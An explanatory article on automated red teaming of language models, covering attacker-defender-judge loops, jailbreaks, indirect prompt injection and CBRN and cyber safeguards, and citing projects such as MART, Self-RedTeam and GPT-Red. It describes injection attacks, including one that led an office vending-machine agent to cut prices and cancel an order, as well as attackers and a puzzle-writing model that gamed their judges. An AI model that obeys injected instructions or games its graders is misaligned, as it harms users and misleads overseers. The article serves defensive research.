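# Automated red teaming with attacker and defender models, and its limits for CBRN and cyber risks

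## What red teaming tests in a language model

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find and fix its weaknesses. With a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it mostly means writing inputs that might get the model to break its developer's rules. At first, people wrote nearly all of these inputs. In automated red teaming, an attacker model writes them, a defender model receives them, and a judge (a program, another model or a person) decides whether each attack succeeded. Developers can then train the defender on the successful attacks and repeat the process. The companies with the most capable models now use automated attackers to test the safeguards meant to stop those models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

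### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red teaming comes from military exercises. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to *Kriegsspiel*, a Prussian tabletop game that they date to 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the same colors in its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems and report what needed repair.

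A security red team has the fairly definite job of getting into a particular network or building. The job is vaguer with a language model. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) discussed this problem after a public competition at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. One challenge was to get a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a math problem, and another was to get it to reveal a fake credit card number. Participants did not have to break into anything, and CSET noted that some experts find this closer to stress testing software than to hacking it. Microsoft's red team stays closer to the security tradition. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes its work as emulating real attacks on complete products, which benchmarks of the model alone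 cannot do.

Official definitions of red teaming are broad enough to cover all of this. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 US executive order that defined the practice as organized testing to find weak points in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and together with its developers. *What is Red Teaming?*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, includes the search for harmful capabilities as well as harmful outputs, which are two rather different tests.

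### What a model can do, and what its safeguards stop

A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards, while a safeguard test measures whether those safeguards stop a determined user from using that ability. People often confuse the two. In a 2025 post on a workshop about AI testing, CSET observed that testers interchangeably use "red teaming" and "capability elicitation", another name for capability testing.

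Suppose a newspaper's chatbot may discuss the daily crossword but must not reveal the solution until the next morning. To test its capability, the newspaper lifts the rule and asks the chatbot to solve 100 puzzles. To test the safeguard, the newspaper restores the rule and has 100 testers try to get a solution out of the chatbot. Two chatbots might each solve 95 puzzles, yet under the rule one reveals nothing and the other reveals solutions to 80 testers. Nobody could have predicted that difference from their identical capability scores. A third chatbot that can barely solve a crossword also reveals no solutions, but only because it has none to reveal. If the newspaper replaces it with a better solver, it may find that the rule never worked.

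OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, includes results from both capability and safeguard tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio ran the capability tests with OpenAI's blocking systems switched off, and Astra scored 57.8% on a virology exam, the highest score SecureBio had seen on it. A version with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. Safeguard tests need benign requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

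Refusals can also distort the results of a capability test. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how that people usually learn only by experience. Astra answered 38 correctly (63.33%), well below the expert baseline of 80%. But it had refused or sidestepped 16 questions, and when OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the baseline. SecureBio leaves refused questions out when scoring its own tests, which here would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. Each method assumes something about how the model would have answered. OpenAI's assumption is the cautious one, but it means that a model that learns to refuse more can get a higher adjusted score without knowing anything new. OpenAI attributes some of Astra's large score increases mostly to this effect.

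Testing a version that does not refuse is cleaner. Developers call this a "helpful-only" model, and OpenAI used one for several of its harder biology tests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, goes further and releases one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but Fable, the version for the general public, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair uses Mythos to measure underlying capability and Fable to measure what ordinary users would encounter. The card needs careful reading, because it describes Mythos as having no safeguards in one place and more permissive ones elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November successors again share one underlying model.

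CSET had similarly suggested that an exercise meant to test guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version of the model for comparison. Testers can then tell whether a model is refusing to answer or is unable to.

Results also depend on when testers get access to the model. Testing an early version without safeguards shows developers the basic risks in time to act on them, but Ahmad and colleagues point out that the findings may be obsolete once the model improves or gains protections. Testing the finished product covers all its protections, but by then the public is using it. Microsoft tested at two stages when it built GPT-4 into its Bing search engine. More than 20 specialists first explored the raw model, and later more than 50 tested Bing Chat with its safeguards on. The later group started from a list of known risks and still found new ones, according to the Frontier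 Model Forum.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the layers of defense

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. Developers define the term slightly differently. OpenAI defines jailbreaks as prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training, while Anthropic, in a 2026 post about the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, uses the term for ways of prompting that bypass its safeguards in general. So an input that gets past the model's refusals but is then caught by a separate filter could count as a jailbreak for OpenAI but not for Anthropic.

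A universal jailbreak works across a set of forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. Universality comes in degrees, and Anthropic scores it as "breadth" in a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. One forbidden answer followed by refusals is of little use, but a broad jailbreak may cover every step. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model of this type, and says it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

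A prompt injection is an instruction that wrongly overrides those of the developer or user. In the direct form, a user tries to override the developer's instructions. In the indirect form, the instruction is in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, and the user may not know it is there. The indirect form differs from a jailbreak because the user is often the victim, and the harm may be a stolen file or an unauthorized payment rather than a forbidden answer.

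Against all this, developers stack several safeguards. For misuse, a request to a model like Astra can meet them roughly in this order:

- Access controls decide who can use the most sensitive capabilities at all. Vetted researchers may get more than the public does.
- Safety training teaches the model itself to refuse.
- Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check the conversation as it happens. At OpenAI a fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model examines those and can block a response.
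- Monitoring and account controls work over a longer period. Reviewers or automated systems look for patterns across an account's activity and can restrict or ban it.

Testing a model without its production safeguards measures only its safety training. OpenAI makes this point about its own main jailbreak tests, which attack the model without those safeguards. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in safety training, but it does not show how many of the remaining 8.5% the production classifiers would have caught.

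Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the combined failure rate only if the layers fail independently. Suppose refusals fail against 10% of attacks and the classifiers also miss 10%. Then 1% of attacks get past both layers if the failures are independent, but 10% do if the same attacks defeat both. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures less likely, but measuring how well this works requires testing the layers together. Even that test may be incomplete, since Ahmad and colleagues note that a version tested before release may lack the account enforcement that the public product will have.

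### Why CBRN and cyber misuse get special treatment

CBRN misuse means using a model to help make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cyber misuse means using a model to break into or damage computer systems, or to extort money from their owners. Cyber misuse is hard to distinguish from legitimate use because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, ranging from secure coding, which is allowed, to ransomware, which is always off limits. Activities such as developing an exploit, a way to take advantage of a software flaw, fall in between. Criminals develop exploits, and so do security professionals whom companies hire to attack their own systems. The difference lies in who is asking and with whose permission, which a model often cannot infer from the text.

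Developers treat CBRN and cyber risks as high-stakes mainly because the worst outcomes are so severe. OpenAI's cyber scenarios include attacks that spread on their own through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that causes billions in losses. Developers also observe few serious attempts to cause such harm. A company can learn about rude or inaccurate answers from millions of ordinary conversations, but it has far fewer real examples of someone trying to build a weapon, and it cannot wait for one to succeed. OpenAI's tests of its misuse monitoring therefore include invented examples of behavior it has not seen in production.

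Red teaming also tests whether a model could supply specialist knowledge, the lack of which has long kept most people from doing this kind of harm. Developers set their risk thresholds by uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other resources available. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. OpenAI put Astra in a comparable category, "High", for biology and chemistry. In cybersecurity, Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive the top rating, "Critical", which means that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

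The need for specialist knowledge also makes testing harder, because most testers cannot tell whether a plausible answer is accurate. A single alarming answer is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, since an attacker would need accurate help with many tasks.

### Experts, crowds and machines

Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024), published that June, is a useful record of the methods in use before automation took over so much of the work. Anthropic grouped them as follows:

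| Group | What it included in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Domain experts | Outside specialists on topics such as child safety and election integrity; national security experts on CBRN, cyber and autonomous AI risks; testers working in other languages and cultures |
| Automated | One model generates attacks, and developers train a model on the results to resist them |
| New modalities | Tests with images as well as text |
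| Open-ended | Paid crowdworkers, from 2022, using their own judgment about what to try; public events such as the one at DEF CON |

The groups overlap, since some describe who attacks and one describes the kind of input. Ahmad and colleagues divide red teaming more simply into manual, automated and mixed methods. In mixed methods, people write a first set of attacks and a model generates more from them.

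Automated red teaming is appealing because testing by people takes so much time and labor. In 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts to study one area of risk in its models. OpenAI recruited 41 outside specialists for GPT-4. Each new model needs testing again, and the results depend on how inventive the testers are. Majumdar and colleagues note that the work can also take a psychological toll on people who spend their days with harmful material. By contrast, an early automated project at Google DeepMind used one language model to question another, called Gopher, and produced about 500,000 test questions. The project tested for offensive replies and leaked data, which are much easier to recognize than dangerous biology.

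Anthropic described a similar gain in 2024. Its experts would decide what to look for and work out by hand what a threat looked like, and a language model would then write hundreds or thousands of variations on their inputs "in a fraction of the time".

Even if each attempt takes little computing, a full program can take a lot. OpenAI estimated that one measured portion of its automated red teaming for Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, or about 23 years on a single chip. That estimate includes only the computing for the model under attack, not for the attackers.

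## How the attacker and defender loop works

An automated red-teaming loop has an attacker, a defender, a judge, a scenario and an update. The scenario specifies what the attacker should get the defender to do, what the attacker can see and change, and how many attempts it has. The update is whatever changes before the next round, usually the weights of one or both models, and it distinguishes a loop from a test.

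### One round

For example, in each exchange of a round, the attacker has one message to get the crossword solution from the newspaper chatbot, which must keep it secret. A program checks whether the chatbot's reply contains the solution. If it does, the attacker scores 1 and the chatbot scores 0; otherwise the scores are reversed. After many such exchanges, the newspaper adjusts the attacker to write more messages like the ones that worked, and the chatbot to give more replies like the ones that kept the secret. The next round starts with the adjusted models.

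As in a safeguard test, the newspaper also has to include ordinary questions and reward the chatbot for answering them, or the chatbot could win by refusing everything.

Most recent loops make these adjustments by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft project, used a version that compares attempts within a group. The attacker tries the same goal several times, and the judge scores each attempt from 0 to 1. In its basic form, the calculation for each attempt is:

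advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose an attacker makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes attempts like the successes more likely and attempts like the failures less likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the attacker learns nothing from that goal.

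The loop works best when the attacker and defender are fairly well matched. Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker alone first, so that the defender does not dominate once it starts learning. The defender's reward is 1 minus the attacker's score on harmful requests, and a separate helpfulness score on benign ones.

### Four arrangements

Developers can put the same parts together in different ways:

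| Arrangement | What learns | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacker, fixed defender | Neither model | A list of failures |
| Rounds of attack and retraining | The defender after each round, and often the attacker | A defender that improves in a few large steps |
| Self-play | Both models during the same training run | A stronger attacker and a more resistant defender |
| Finished attacker as a data source | A new model, trained on the attacker's output | A more resistant new model |

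Some projects fall between these. A developer can train an attacker against a fixed defender, which finds more failures but does not fix them. Bullwinkel and colleagues train two models in short turns, freezing one while the other learns, which is nearly self-play.

A defender that improves against a fixed attacker may only have learned to resist that attacker's usual attacks. In self-play, both models keep changing, so a 20% attack success rate could come from two weak models or two strong ones. To tell which model has improved, researchers need to test each one against opponents from outside the training run.

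### From finding failures to repairing them

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind project that put half a million questions to a fixed defender, the chatbot Gopher. Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, was both attacker and target, and a smaller version of it, trained to recognize offensive text, was the judge. When the attacker simply listed questions to ask someone, 3.7% of the chatbot's replies were offensive, a total of 18,444 failures.

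Perez and colleagues then used those failures to improve the attacker. In the most aggressive setting, reinforcement learning raised the rate of offensive replies to over 40%, though the questions became repetitive. They did not change the chatbot itself, but they suggested repairs, such as removing an offensive joke that occurred 546 times in Gopher's training text. They also proposed training the attacker and target together to repeatedly find and fix failures, but left that to future work.

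Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, added the repair step. Their team at Meta started both attacker and defender from a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, and wrote about 2,400 adversarial prompts by hand, some for training and some for testing. A round went like this:

1. The attacker received prompts that had succeeded in the previous round and wrote similar new ones.
2. The defender answered the new prompts.
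3. Two judge models scored each answer, one for safety and the other for helpfulness.
4. Prompts that had drawn unsafe answers became training examples for the attacker.
5. Answers that scored well on both safety and helpfulness became training examples for the defender.

Under this selection rule, when the defender gave only one answer to each prompt, a successful attack helped train the attacker but not the defender, which was trained on attacks it had already handled well. Ge and colleagues got more safe answers by giving the defender a safety instruction in the first round and by sampling several answers to each prompt in the last.

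The share of unsafe answers, according to the safety judge, changed as follows:

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's hand-written test set | 31.38% | 15.43% | 10.11% | 5.85% | 4.79% |
| A public test set from Anthropic | 26.73% | 15.05% | 9.99% | 7.31% | 6.92% |
| The attacker's newest prompts | – | 29.74% | 31.89% | 20.33% | 10.21% |

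In round 2, the attacker's success rate rose slightly even though the defender had improved on both fixed test sets, so the attacker was keeping up. By round 4 it had fallen behind, and only about 10% of its attacks succeeded. Ge and colleagues stopped there because they could no longer collect enough training data for another round. An attacker running out of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. They suggested that further progress would need attacks from people or other automated methods.

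On Meta's test set, the share of unsafe answers fell from 31.38% to 4.79%, a reduction of 84.7%, but the judge that scored the answers had also selected the training data. Human reviewers found a smaller reduction of about 54%, from 17.2% to 8.0%. They rated 4.2% of answers unsafe for Llama 2-Chat, a Meta model that people had red teamed extensively. The loop closed much of the gap with Llama 2-Chat using far less human work, but helpfulness scores fell by 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds.

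In its June 2024 post on red teaming, Anthropic described a similar cycle of "red team" attacks and "blue team" training that it could run repeatedly. The post shows that a leading developer had taken up the idea, but it includes no results on how well the cycle worked.

### One model in both roles

When the attacker and defender are retrained in rounds, each trains against a slightly outdated version of the other. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed that delay in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Their system, Self-RedTeam, first appeared in 2025 and uses a single model as both attacker and defender.

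Each game starts from one of 26,000 requests, half of them harmful and half benign. The model first acts as the attacker and rewrites the request. It tries to make a harmful request harder to recognize as harmful, or a benign one look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The same model then acts as the defender and responds, seeing only the rewritten request. In both roles it can reason privately before it writes.

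A separate judge model then gives yes-or-no verdicts on whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender gains points for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering benign ones. The attacker gains points when the defender does the opposite, including when the defender refuses a benign request. The attacker also gets a reward for keeping the original request's intent, which prevents it from turning every request into a harmful one.

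Liu and colleagues support this design with a result from game theory. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The players are at a Nash equilibrium if neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If a plain refusal always scores zero, the defender's average score at equilibrium cannot be negative, because the defender could do better by refusing every prompt. If some prompt drew a reply that scored below zero, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, so the players would not be at equilibrium. Every reply at equilibrium must therefore score zero or more, which in this setup means that the judge considers it safe.

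Real training may never reach this equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching it exactly is hard, and their practical version adds training goals beyond the zero-sum game. The guarantee also depends on the judge, because the defender can give a dangerous answer at equilibrium if the judge wrongly labels that answer safe.

The experiments used five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 14 billion weights. Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam cut attack success rates by up to 95%, but the reduction depended heavily on the test. For one Llama model, the rate fell by about 95% on plainly worded harmful requests, from an already low 6.3% to 0.3%. On a set of disguised requests, the same model's rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. When an outside automated attacker that plans over several turns targeted a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the rate fell only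 from 88% to 80%.

A comparison with ordinary safety training gives better evidence for self-play itself. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on fixed attacks and another through self-play. The disguised requests succeeded 74.2% of the time against the original model, 50.5% against the copy trained on fixed attacks, and 37.2% against the self-play copy. The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more varied in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

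Both of those copies had extra training on ordinary conversation. Without it, self-play brought the success rate down further, to 27.2%, but the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 36.9 to 21.0. With the extra training the score was 38.1, so keeping the model useful meant giving up part of the safety gain.

### GPT-Red's scenarios and rewards

Self-RedTeam's models are small by current standards. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI applied self-play to much larger models and let the attacker use tools. They started the attacker from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

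GPT-Red's main task is prompt injection, particularly the indirect form, where the attack is in material the defender reads while working. The defender is an agent, a model that carries out a task with tools such as a browser, an email account or a code editor.

A threat model defines what an attacker can know and do. In these scenarios, GPT-Red can alter one tool response, such as a web page or an email, or a limited set of ordinary files. It cannot change privileged files, such as the one that holds a user's standing instructions. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original version of whatever it will alter, and it can query the defender a limited number of times. Sometimes it also receives a record of everything the defender did in response and the probabilities the defender assigned to its words, which few outside attackers would have.

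Wallace and colleagues built most of the scenarios from tasks OpenAI already used to train its models. They pause a task partway through and let the attacker edit something the defender is about to read. As OpenAI adds new kinds of tasks to its training, it can turn those into attack scenarios too.

One round has seven steps:

1. The training system selects a task and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data.
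3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender, revises them and submits one. The practice attempts do not count.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red scores zero for it.
5. The system inserts a valid attack into the task, and the defender continues from that point.
6. The system scores both sides.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both sides.

Revising an attack in response to feedback, as in step 3, makes better use of a limited number of attempts. In a test with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that this worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, especially when the number was large.

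The attacker and defender have opposed rewards, but one side's reward often depends on more than the other side's failure. In indirect injection, GPT-Red earns its reward if a valid attack achieves the goal. The defender must both resist the attack and complete the user's original task, so it does not earn the full reward if it stops work at the first suspicious sentence. In direct injection, a program can often check whether the defender broke a rule, and the rewards are more often symmetrical. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible, and the attacker tries to raise that score while the defender tries to lower it.

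### Many defenders instead of one

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of methods. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against a population of defenders with different weaknesses, including OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. They describe GPT-Red's defenders as learning alongside it, but in one experiment they used nine frozen defenders. Attacks that worked on one of these often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses.

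A smaller experiment tested whether the attacker needs to learn at all. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker:

- a frozen model with instructions to attack
- a frozen model that could also try its attacks on the defender and revise them
- an attacker that learned through self-play

Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and were the most robust on held-out tests. This is direct evidence that a learning attacker trains defenders better than a fixed one. But the experiment covered only direct prompt injection and used a smaller defender, so it does not show how large the advantage would be for other attacks or for a full production model.

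Self-play can also go in circles if each side learns to counter the other's latest tactics and forgets how to counter earlier ones. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues saved versions of both models during training and tested them against one another. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender. Attackers that trained against a single unchanging defender did well against that model but worse against others.

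GPT-Red's attacks also worked on a live system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and canceling another customer's order.

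### Using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6

After finishing GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, a family of models released in July 2026. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that outsiders cannot use the skills it learned.

OpenAI had used earlier versions in the same way. Wallace and colleagues date this to GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the research, dates it to GPT-5.3. The published results for GPT-5.6 include the following:

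| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | Fails on 0.05% |
| OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark | One-sixth as many failures as OpenAI's best model of four months earlier |
| A family of direct injections found by an early GPT-Red | Resists 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red, in a copy of a 2025 public competition | Fewer than 4% succeed |
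| Human-written attacks from that competition | Resists all of them |
| Held-out indirect injections | Resists between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |

The failure rate in the first row is 0.05%, or one in 2,000, while in the last row GPT-5.6 fails almost half the time on the hardest held-out set. The first row covers direct injections and the last covers indirect ones. Wallace and colleagues also deliberately made the held-out sets difficult. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one set of tasks from each broad area, such as web search, and excluded agentic coding from this training.

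The held-out range is the better guide to how GPT-5.6 might handle a capable attacker with unfamiliar methods, since such an attacker would not choose weak attacks. It may make the model look somewhat worse than it is, because some test cases have ambiguous or mistaken labels, so no model could get a perfect score. The 0.05% figure shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's usual direct attacks. Success rates vary widely even among these attacks, and the family in the table's third row still succeeds about 4% of the time.

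It is harder to determine how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. The published comparisons use older models, which differ from GPT-5.6 in many other ways, instead of a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Several of those older models had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. The experiment with frozen attackers makes it likely that self-play contributed, but it does not show how much it contributed in the final model.

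OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 had become safer merely by doing less. It reports that the model kept its general capabilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests by default.

### What GPT-Red practiced less

Wallace and colleagues state that GPT-Red has had less training on image-based attacks, multi-turn attacks and content-policy jailbreaks, among which they count biological, chemical and cyber requests. GPT-Red has therefore had less training on most of the CBRN and cyber misuse that developers worry about.

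Resistance to prompt injection may not carry over to these requests. A defender must recognize that the requested help is dangerous to resist a jailbreak, but it can resist an indirect injection by working out whose instructions to follow. A model could learn to ignore every instruction hidden in a web page without learning which chemistry questions to refuse. The attacks OpenAI added to GPT-5.6's training and those in the robustness tests above were all prompt injections, so the 0.05% failure rate provides no direct evidence about CBRN misuse.

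Cyber risks fall on both sides of this division. Some of GPT-Red's goals are cyber harms, such as stealing data, running untrusted code or deleting files, but the victim is the person using the agent. Training against these attacks makes an agent safer to use, but it does not test whether the model would help its user break into someone else's network.

Wallace and colleagues do not explain why jailbreaks received less training, but one likely reason is that jailbreaks are harder to score. A program can check whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address, but judging an answer about biology takes specialist knowledge.

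Few attackers and defenders are trained on longer conversations, which adds to the problem because serious misuse usually takes many steps. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that offensive replies became more common as adversarial conversations went on. Yet Ge and colleagues left longer conversations to future work, and each Self-RedTeam game consists of one request and one reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers to adapt to each reply over several turns, but used much smaller models than OpenAI's.

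According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, alongside testing by experts and outside groups. When someone reports a jailbreak after release, OpenAI reproduces it, addresses it and tests again. This process is closer to rounds of attack and repair than to self-play.

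## How a successful attack is judged

The attacker and the chatbot learn only from the judge's scores. Suppose the newspaper's judge is a program that searches each reply for the crossword solution, and today's solution is OCEAN. If the chatbot gives an obvious hint without using the word, the program finds no match. The attacker gets no reward for a real leak, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give such hints. If the attacker asks where whales live and the chatbot answers "in the ocean", the program wrongly counts a leak. Training then makes the attacker more likely to ask such questions and the chatbot less likely to mention the ocean.

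If the judge misses a harmful response, the training loop rewards the defender for it, which is worse than leaving the harm unfixed. A false alarm wastes training and can make the defender less useful.

### Programs, rubrics and people

| Judge | Suitable tasks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Outcomes that leave a definite trace, such as a leaked password or a deleted file | Detects only what its author thought to check |
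| Model with a written rubric | Free text, where harm depends on meaning | Makes mistakes that an attacker can learn to exploit |
| Person | New or disputed cases, and checks on the other judges | Slow and expensive, and may lack the necessary expertise |

OpenAI used programs as judges in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a training dataset later used in some of the GPT-Red experiments. In each task, a high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, conflicts with a lower-priority message from the attacker, and a short Python program grades the reply. The researchers chose programs because model judges are prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The attacker can change only the lower-priority message, so it cannot alter the test for success.

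Grading programs can also contain mistakes. A language model drafted the tasks and grading programs, along with sample replies that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues ran each program on its samples, discarded the programs that gave wrong results, and reviewed the rest by hand.

The training left out jailbreaks because a program cannot grade them objectively, but it seems to have helped with harmful requests anyway. GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the model also received a written safety policy, its unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Training on attacks that a program can grade may therefore also improve safety in areas where such grading is impossible. However, model judges scored many of the wider tests, so this evidence depends partly on the kind of judge that the training avoided.

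Some tasks need both a program and a rubric. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the public competition that OpenAI later copied to test GPT-Red. An attack usually had to make an agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. A program checked the action by comparing the agent's tool use with the target. A model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the reply had to score above 7 on each. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the program and two used only the model. Dziemian and colleagues chose the threshold from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data, so their count of 8,648 successful attacks depends partly on their judgment.

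Writing a rubric for every goal by hand would be slow. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a large language model writes a rubric for each goal, and a much smaller model or the target itself applies it. This lets researchers train an attacker on goals for which no strong judge is available. But a target that fails to recognize an answer as dangerous when writing it may also fail to do so when judging it.

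People are too slow to score every attempt in a large training run, but they can check how reliable an automated judge is. In Meta's MART project, for example, human reviewers' ratings showed a much smaller safety improvement than the judge model's scores did.

### Scoring refusals in GPT-Red

GPT-Red's jailbreak judge uses a rubric to score how close an answer comes to the most harmful one possible. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, this score can distinguish a partial answer from a flat refusal, which gives the attacker something to improve on early in training, when most attacks fail.

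Wallace and colleagues exclude two kinds of attack from these tasks:

- Attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The defender's answer would give the user nothing materially new.
- Attacks that do not resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

Both filters stop the attacker model from earning easy rewards, but the plausibility filter also narrows the test by excluding implausible attacks that a real attacker could use.

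The prompt-injection tasks have their own validity rules. For example, an attack may have to keep the format of the web page or tool response it replaces, or stay under a length limit. Programs and models together check that attacks follow these rules. Wallace and colleagues call these checks highly effective, based on a qualitative assessment.

They list ambiguous labels, mistaken labels and reward noise among the flaws in their robustness tests. Reward noise generally means that the judge gives the wrong score.

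Such errors matter most when a model is close to a perfect score. GPT-5.6 got its perfect result on the 2025 competition's human-written attacks only after a person reviewed one attack that the grader had marked as successful and found that the grader was wrong. That correction was reasonable, but reviewing only a model's apparent failures can raise its score and not lower it, so a balanced check would also sample the apparent passes.

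### Reward without a real failure

The whale question earns the attacker a reward because the newspaper wants the chatbot to keep the puzzle secret, but its program tests only whether one word appears. When a test differs from the rule it is meant to enforce, an attacker can satisfy the test without causing the harm. The attacker does not need to intend this, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

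Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous edge cases in direct prompt injection. They made a separate test category for attacks that rely on unclear instructions or flaws in the reward. A defender can improve on such a test by learning how the grader applies a rule, but this may not make the defender safer.

An attacker can also win by making the task so hard that the defender cannot follow its instructions. A safeguard test should not count this failure as disobedience, so Guo and colleagues kept their tasks simple.

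An attacker can also take a shortcut by changing the intent of the request. When Liu and colleagues trained Self-RedTeam's attacker alone against a fixed defender, the attacker kept winning, but only about 60% of its rewrites still matched the original intent.

An attack that confuses the defender may also confuse a model judge. This happened in Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 project that searched automatically for varied attacks. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behavior, includes an account from Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the project's researchers. The first version of the system kept whichever prompts got the highest "unsafe" score from a classifier. Some prompts were so unlike the classifier's training data that it began marking safe replies as unsafe. The search favored those prompts and filled its archive with attacks that did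 not work. The team switched to a judge that compares replies instead of scoring them one by one, which Samvelyan said was more resistant to the problem.

The judge's verdict also depends on what it reads. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that described its simple puzzles as requiring advanced skills, and the second copied those descriptions. The researchers solved this by removing the comments before labeling. A red-teaming judge could similarly read only the defender's reply, but it often needs to see the request to tell whether the reply is harmful.

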